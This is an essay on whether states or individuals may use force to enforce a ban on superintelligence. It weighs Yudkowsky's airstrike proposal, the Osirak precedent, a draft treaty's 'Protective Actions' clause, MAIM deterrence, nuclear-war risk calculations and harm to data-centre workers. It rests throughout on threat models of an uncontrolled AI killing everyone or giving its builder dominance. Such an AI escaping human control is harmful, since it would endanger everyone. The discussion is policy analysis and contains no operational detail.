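Slow institutions are a harder problem than corrupt ones. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Legislators could be honest and open to persuasion and still act too late. Open elections and courts give campaigners somewhere to turn, but they can't guarantee the right decision in time. Someone who believes the warnings about AI and still obeys the law accepts some risk that everyone will die as a result.

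Still, violence wouldn't produce a law any sooner. When one reader asked Yudkowsky what should happen if lawmakers refuse to act, another replied that private fighters would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, among others, which would be much harder than winning in a legislature. If that is right, violent resistance to AI development would fail the requirement of a reasonable chance of success even if the political system were thoroughly corrupt.

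The answer could change if a government cancelled elections and imprisoned its critics to protect an AI project, because citizens would then have a much stronger claim to resist it. Before taking up arms, they would still have to consider whether strikes and mass refusal could succeed.

### Would a ban need a tyranny?

Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence could be banned without a worldwide tyranny, which opponents of regulation sometimes say would be necessary. He says that in the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons. Governments greatly slowed the spread of those weapons without requiring anyone to take daily orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For nearly everybody, he argues, a rule against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre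 would add very little to the list of things they mustn't do.

Locke defined tyranny as the use of power beyond what anyone has a right to. On that definition, a strict ban isn't tyrannical if officials enforce it within the law and the public can repeal it. But even a lawful ban could be oppressive if enforcing it meant watching everyone, and whether it would depends largely on what the ban forbids.

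Yudkowsky's organisation proposes gathering the expensive, specialised chips used for advanced AI into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Inspecting those sites would directly affect few people. Stop AI demands the destruction of every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4. This would affect far more people, because individuals already keep copies of such models on their own computers, and enforcing the demand fully could mean searching homes.

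A narrow ban may also become more intrusive over time. One reader pointed out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has enormous commercial value and a low barrier to entry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a forbidden system takes 100,000 specialised chips today and that better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it would take about 98 chips (100,000 ÷ 2^10), which a small business could afford. Officials would then have to track much smaller purchases or restrict the research that keeps lowering the number, and restricting research also restricts speech.

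A ban on the largest AI projects doesn't require tyranny, at least at first, but a permanent ban might require more and more surveillance. Legislators could limit that danger by making the ban expire unless they voted to renew it, and by forbidding the police to use records of chip sales for anything except enforcing it. Those limits would protect citizens from their government, but they wouldn't stop the number of chips needed to build advanced AI from falling.

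## Force between states: preventive attacks and the enforcement of an AI treaty

A national ban on superintelligence can't close a data centre in a country that hasn't adopted it. If that country's government refuses to act, there is no world police force to make arrests, and no court can be sure its rulings will be obeyed. Inside a well-run state, a company can learn the rules, answer an accusation before a judge and campaign to change the law. But a government that bombs a data centre abroad may have written the rule, judged the evidence and carried out the sentence itself, which puts it in much the same position as a person in Locke's state of nature, but with military power.

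### The law on attacking another country

The United Nations Charter of 1945 is the nearest thing states have to a shared law on force. Article 2(4) forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. There are two main exceptions. Article 51 lets a state defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", and Article 42 lets the UN Security Council authorise force against a threat to international peace. Authorisation takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

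Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before it uses force. Many accept a *pre-emptive* attack, which is made against an imminent threat. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the Caroline, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A *preventive* attack is made against a threat that the attacker expects later, and few lawyers think Article 51 of the UN Charter permits one. An unfinished data centre is not an armed attack, and its builders may not intend any harm.

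A treaty among some countries doesn't change this for the rest. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. If the United States and China agreed to ban superintelligence, a third country that hadn't joined could build it without breaching the treaty. The two couldn't lawfully authorize each other to attack that country either, because Article 103 of the Charter gives members' duties under the Charter priority over their other agreements.

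The Security Council can bind states that haven't joined a treaty, since every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution on superintelligence would give enforcement a far better legal basis than a treaty between a few governments. But all five permanent members would have to support the resolution or abstain, and any of them could later veto action against itself.

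### Osirak

The best-known test of the rule against preventive attack came on 7 June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not begun operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said that Iraq intended to make nuclear bombs, that diplomacy had failed, and that bombing the reactor after it started up would have endangered the people of Baghdad. Iraq, unlike Israel, had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had reported no Iraqi violation.

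Twelve days later the Security Council, including Israel's closest ally, the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the strike as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The Council said that Iraq was entitled to redress and asked Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors, but it imposed no sanctions. When Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the Council did nothing. Its silence suggests that governments sometimes tolerate attacks they wouldn't be willing to permit, though it doesn't make those attacks lawful.

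Philosophers are more divided than the Council was. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer allows a state to strike first if its enemy plainly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He thinks Israel met these conditions in 1967, when Egypt massed troops near its border. He rejects wars fought only to keep a rival from growing stronger. Osirak falls between these cases. In a 2002 article against invading Iraq, he described its defenders' argument that an immediate attack was the only reasonable response even though the danger wasn't imminent.

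The legal philosopher David Luban argues in *Preventive War* (2004) that letting every state attack to prevent future dangers would make wars more common, because each of two rivals could treat the other's growth as a reason to strike and would know that the other was thinking the same. He makes a narrow exception for a state threatened by a "rogue" regime whose militarism, record of violence and growing arsenal make an attack very likely. He thinks imminence matters mostly as a sign of high probability, so other strong evidence can sometimes replace it.

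Both accounts use hostile intent as a criterion, but a government that wants superintelligence to cure diseases may have none. Someone who favours a strike could reply that intent matters only because it makes harm likely, so if the technology itself makes harm likely, the builder's good intentions don't remove the danger. That is a reasonable extension of Luban's argument, but it would require evidence about the technology that other governments could accept, and experts still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Without such evidence, Luban's worry about rivals becomes more serious, because any country with a large AI programme could look like a lawful target to some other government.

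It is also unclear whether the Osirak attack achieved its purpose. Yudkowsky cites it as a precedent and says that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the strike, and that the strike led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret one with far more staff and money. If she is right, the attack replaced a reactor that inspectors could visit with a secret programme. An attack on a known data centre might have the same effect on a government determined to continue.

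### What the TIME article asked for

In a 2023 article, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, members should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

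In the passage that caused the most alarm, Yudkowsky wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that he wanted the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that wouldn't stop. His article doesn't say this. Yudkowsky explained that he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate with nuclear weapons after a conventional strike.

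He repeats the point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he calls the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs since 1945. His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats say that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea closed it. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since it would not survive the exchange, but he would go ahead with the strike despite the risk.

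An earlier remark by Yudkowsky is harder to defend. When someone asked on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent human-level AI, he replied that there should be enough survivors to form a viable reproductive population with a sustainable food supply, because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the post, worried that some people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike, but deleting it didn't retract the underlying comparison between a war with survivors and extinction. If the only alternative were certain extinction, such a war would be less bad. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can't reason this way, because she would be risking billions of lives to prevent something that probably wouldn't happen.

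Yudkowsky concedes that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would strike an outsider. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan. He says he described the force openly because laws and treaties depend on it, and because people can't judge whether a treaty is worth its harms if its supporters hide them. He also doubts that there is much moral difference between threatening such force and using it. This standard is demanding but useful, because it requires anyone who supports an enforced treaty in the hope that no country will defy it to say what should happen if one does.

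He also thinks vague threats start wars. According to one account he cites, Hitler took the polite language of Britain's warnings over Poland in 1939 as a sign that Britain would back down, and Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake about Kuwait. A clear warning gives a government the chance to avoid an attack, much as a known law lets a citizen avoid arrest. But issuing a warning doesn't give a state any authority over the state it warns.

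### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, turns the idea into the text of a treaty. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing Executive Council. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times the proposed maximum.

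Treaty members would have to use monitored facilities to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council agreed by consensus to inspect a suspected site, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

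If all this fails, Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

| Question | What Article XII provides | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | Any member state | Whether other members must agree first; the article doesn't require it |
| Against whom? | Any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement | Why outsiders are subject to a rule they never accepted |
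| On what grounds? | "Credible evidence" that someone is trying to build or release superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to try | Who decides whether the evidence is credible |
| When? | As a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies | What counts as an emergency |
| Within what limits? | The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must not serve to annex land, change a regime or take resources | How many deaths would be disproportionate |
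| Until when? | Until the coalition confirms that the work has stopped, the other side gives up its chips, or the acting state decides that the danger has passed | What happens if the coalition and the acting state disagree |
| Who checks? | The Executive Council, after the action has begun | How it would restrain the United States or China, which both sit on it |

As soon as security permits, the acting state must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions.

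These rules are much better than none because they give a suspected country a way to end the attack and make it harder for an attacker to turn a raid into a conquest. Scher and colleagues admit that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unspoken, but they state it because they think clarity deters cheating, and because written conditions make abuse easier to recognise.

The legal argument is weaker. The draft bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 and calls them "pre-emptive", but a state could act against a project years from success if it aimed at superintelligence. In ordinary legal terms that is preventive force, which the Security Council condemned in 1981. The precedents are also mixed. The 1998 American and British bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's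 nuclear sites in June 2025 all show that powerful states use force against weapons programmes. But the Council didn't authorise the strikes on Iran, and lawyers dispute whether its earlier resolutions covered the bombing of Iraq. The sanctions on Iran are a better precedent, because the Council imposed them and Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015.

The procedure also protects members better than outsiders. An accused member gets five days to reply, and it can complain to the Executive Council if another member misuses a Protective Action. The draft gives no similar protection to a country that never joined, although Article XII exposes that country to the same attack. The procedure would come closer to lawful force if it gave outsiders a hearing and required the Executive Council to approve any strike beforehand except in a real emergency. The approval requirement would let China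 or the United States block a justified strike, so the draft's supporters would presumably be reluctant to accept it.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not they sign a treaty. They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

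A country racing to build superintelligence could lose control of the system, which might then kill everyone, or keep control and possibly use it to dominate its rivals. Both risks give rivals a strong reason to stop the project. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the site, though Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing would probably be unnecessary. A government that expects this response has little to gain from racing. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this form of deterrence is already the default among the leading powers.

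*Superintelligence Strategy* doubts that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a pause and, without inspections, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It concludes that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". The draft agreement reflects much of this criticism, which is why it contains both inspections and Article XII. The two proposals differ mainly in the purpose of the threat. MAIM would deter a bid for dominance while ordinary AI services carried on, and the standoff isn't meant to last for decades. The treaty would stop all work towards superintelligence until the members agreed that it was safe.

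Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas no equally clear event shows when an AI project has become intolerable. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state has to detect a dangerous project in time, but may miss one that advances through better methods instead of bigger data centres. It may also attack a harmless project by mistake.

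A country whose AI project fails also faces a milder punishment than one that starts a nuclear war, which may lose its cities. It loses money and time, and can try again somewhere better hidden. If governments expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, some would take that risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer remedies for some of these problems. They want states to agree on what each step of escalation means, to put large data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody sabotages a site that only runs consumer services. These proposals are sensible, but together they make up a good part of a treaty. MAIM is also a prediction about what states will do, and it could be right even if the sabotage were illegal and wrong, so it doesn't justify force between states.

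### The danger of nuclear war

A strike on a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, the catastrophe most like the one the strike is meant to prevent. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a strike has a 50% chance of ending an AI project that might kill all eight billion. The strike would then save lives on average only if the project were more than 1.25 times as likely to kill everyone as the strike was to start such a war.

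| Chance that the project would kill everyone | Expected deaths averted by the strike | Chance of nuclear war at which expected deaths are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 million | 0.8% |
| 10% | 400 million | 8% |
| 90% | 3.6 billion | 72% |

In the second row, for example, 0.10 × 0.50 × 8 billion is 400 million, which is 8% of five billion. A leader who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty could accept a very high risk of war, while one who puts the danger at 1% should accept hardly any. Counting future generations would favour the strike, because extinction would prevent them from existing and a war with survivors might not. But a nuclear war might destroy the cooperation that an AI ban needs, and the survivors of a war fought over AI safety might refuse to pursue it any further.

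Nobody can estimate these chances well, and the two governments would estimate them differently. Critics of the TIME article asked readers to imagine the demand reversed. If China gave the United States six months to close OpenAI or face airstrikes, American leaders would almost certainly refuse, partly for fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. They might also build faster and hide the work. Other nuclear powers would probably react the same way unless they shared the fear of AI.

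A coalition that included both the United States and China would avoid the most dangerous confrontation, one between the two of them, for as long as it lasted. It would mainly threaten weaker countries, and even some of those could resist. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor but held back, largely because a war on the Korean peninsula could have killed enormous numbers of people. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

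Governments have also decided against preventive attacks that seemed reasonable at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the war they feared never came. A supporter of strikes can answer that deterrence worked on China because its leaders wanted to survive, whereas a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from retaliation. That difference is real, but it must be weighed against a long record of frightened officials overestimating how badly a rival's progress would end.

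### False alarms, pretexts and exemptions

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming it was hiding banned weapons. Investigators later found no stockpiles. The war and the violence that followed killed well over a hundred thousand people. Historians still argue about how much the leaders were mistaken and how much they wanted an excuse to invade.

Violations of an AI treaty might be even harder to verify. Large projects now need thousands of specialised chips, which intelligence agencies have some hope of finding. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. The draft's ban on research is meant to prevent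 this, but Scher and colleagues accept that a small effort might need only a few researchers and ordinary equipment, and could be hard to detect. States would therefore tend to have the weakest evidence for a strike against the projects that are hardest to inspect.

An attacker could also exploit the uncertainty. Many countries have data centres that could train AI, so a government that wanted to hurt a rival could usually find one to call suspicious. Article XII forbids using a Protective Action as a pretext for conquest or wider military aims. It doesn't mention crippling a commercial competitor, though its general rule that actions must serve only to prevent superintelligence would cover that. A review after the bombing might establish that the stated reason was false, but by then the chips would be destroyed and the competitor set back by years.

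Great powers are unlikely to let anyone apply such rules to them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the others promise not to acquire them. The draft agreement is fairer on paper, because its limits also bind its founders, the United States and China. But inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so either founder could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own spies to watch the other, as the draft expects. The United States also abandoned the 2015 agreement with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it, so a smaller country might reasonably doubt that it would gain anything by complying.

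Unequal enforcement falls short of Kant's standard of law that binds everyone on the same terms. But it doesn't give a country too weak to retaliate the right to endanger everyone just because a stronger one would get away with it. A police force that never arrests the rich is unjust, yet it may still stop a poor man from poisoning a reservoir. The unfairness still weakens the coalition's claim to enforce a common rule and gives outsiders a good reason to demand seats on the Council before they accept its authority.

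### The people in the building

Technicians, guards and cleaners work in data centres, and a strike could kill some of them. Few of them would be liable to lethal force except on the broadest accounts of liability. The laws of war would treat them as civilians, and would also protect the building unless it made an effective contribution to military action. A state that attacked a data centre to enforce an AI treaty could therefore break those laws as well as the UN Charter.

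Suppose a strike on an AI data center would kill some of its workers. If side constraints apply to governments, they might forbid the strike altogether. The strike aims to disable machines and would work just as well if the building were empty, so it doesn't use the workers as a means. A defender of double effect could permit their deaths as an unintended side effect if the danger averted were great enough and the attackers had done what they could to spare them. But Foot and Thomson both think doctors may not make a gas that would save five patients if making it releases fumes that kill another, and a missile also creates a new danger.

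If that verdict holds however many lives are at stake, it rules out nearly every modern war, including wars of self-defence, because bombs aimed at soldiers almost always kill some civilians. Pacifists can accept this, but anyone else has to say that it takes less to override the constraint on causing deaths as a side effect than the constraint on murder. Preventing everyone's death is then a much stronger reason to override it than saving the five lives in the hospital.

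The workers also differ from Foot's patient, who would have been safe if the doctors had done nothing. If a superintelligence killed everyone, it would kill the technician too. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and a strike would end the danger but has a 20% chance of killing her. The strike would make her safer. If the project has only a 10% chance of killing everyone, the strike would make her less safe, and she can complain that the attackers are sacrificing her for other people. Even in the first case, nobody has asked her, and she may think the attackers are wrong about the danger.

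Warning the staff before an attack would answer much of this objection. The laws of war require attackers to warn civilians when circumstances permit, and a coalition that had spent weeks demanding a site's closure could tell the people working there when to leave. But a warning also gives the host government time to defend the building or to keep people inside as shields. If the government used workers as shields, it would share the blame for their deaths, but the workers would still have done nothing to lose their protection as civilians.

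Deliberately killing researchers should be judged separately from attacking facilities. Article XII lists hardware and facilities and doesn't mention people, but some campaigns against weapons programmes have targeted people too. Gunmen and bombers have murdered several Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010, and Iran blames Israel. An AI researcher has the same rights against a foreign state as against a private attacker, and her government's refusal to sign a treaty doesn't take them away.

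Measures short of war can also kill innocent people. Yudkowsky acknowledges that sanctions might starve families. The draft treats economic sanctions as a step to take before military action, which is usually right, since sanctions can be narrow and governments can lift them. But broad sanctions that caused a famine would be worse than the destruction of an empty building. Necessity requires a coalition to compare the harm each measure would do, rather than assume that military action would do more.

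Even a firm believer in side constraints could accept a strike that met these conditions. The evidence would have to persuade governments with no stake in the outcome, the builder would have to have refused a real chance to stop, and the attackers would have to have cleared nearly everyone from the site. A strike on a crowded building in a nuclear-armed country, based on one agency's secret report, would meet none of these conditions. Most cases that governments would face would probably fall between these two, and neither the Charter nor the draft agreement clearly specifies who should decide them.

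### Statements about human control

Governments have begun to discuss the danger but are far from agreeing on rules. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained that promise.

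On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

An enforceable rule would have to define what a country may not build, give inspectors the right to look, and set consequences for violations. None of these statements does so. They could still be useful first steps, since Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to develop in stages that begin with transparency and building confidence, and a working channel for incidents might stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But "human control" does not limit how powerful a system may be, so a government could sign every one of these declarations and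 still build superintelligence, as long as it believed that its own engineers would remain in charge.
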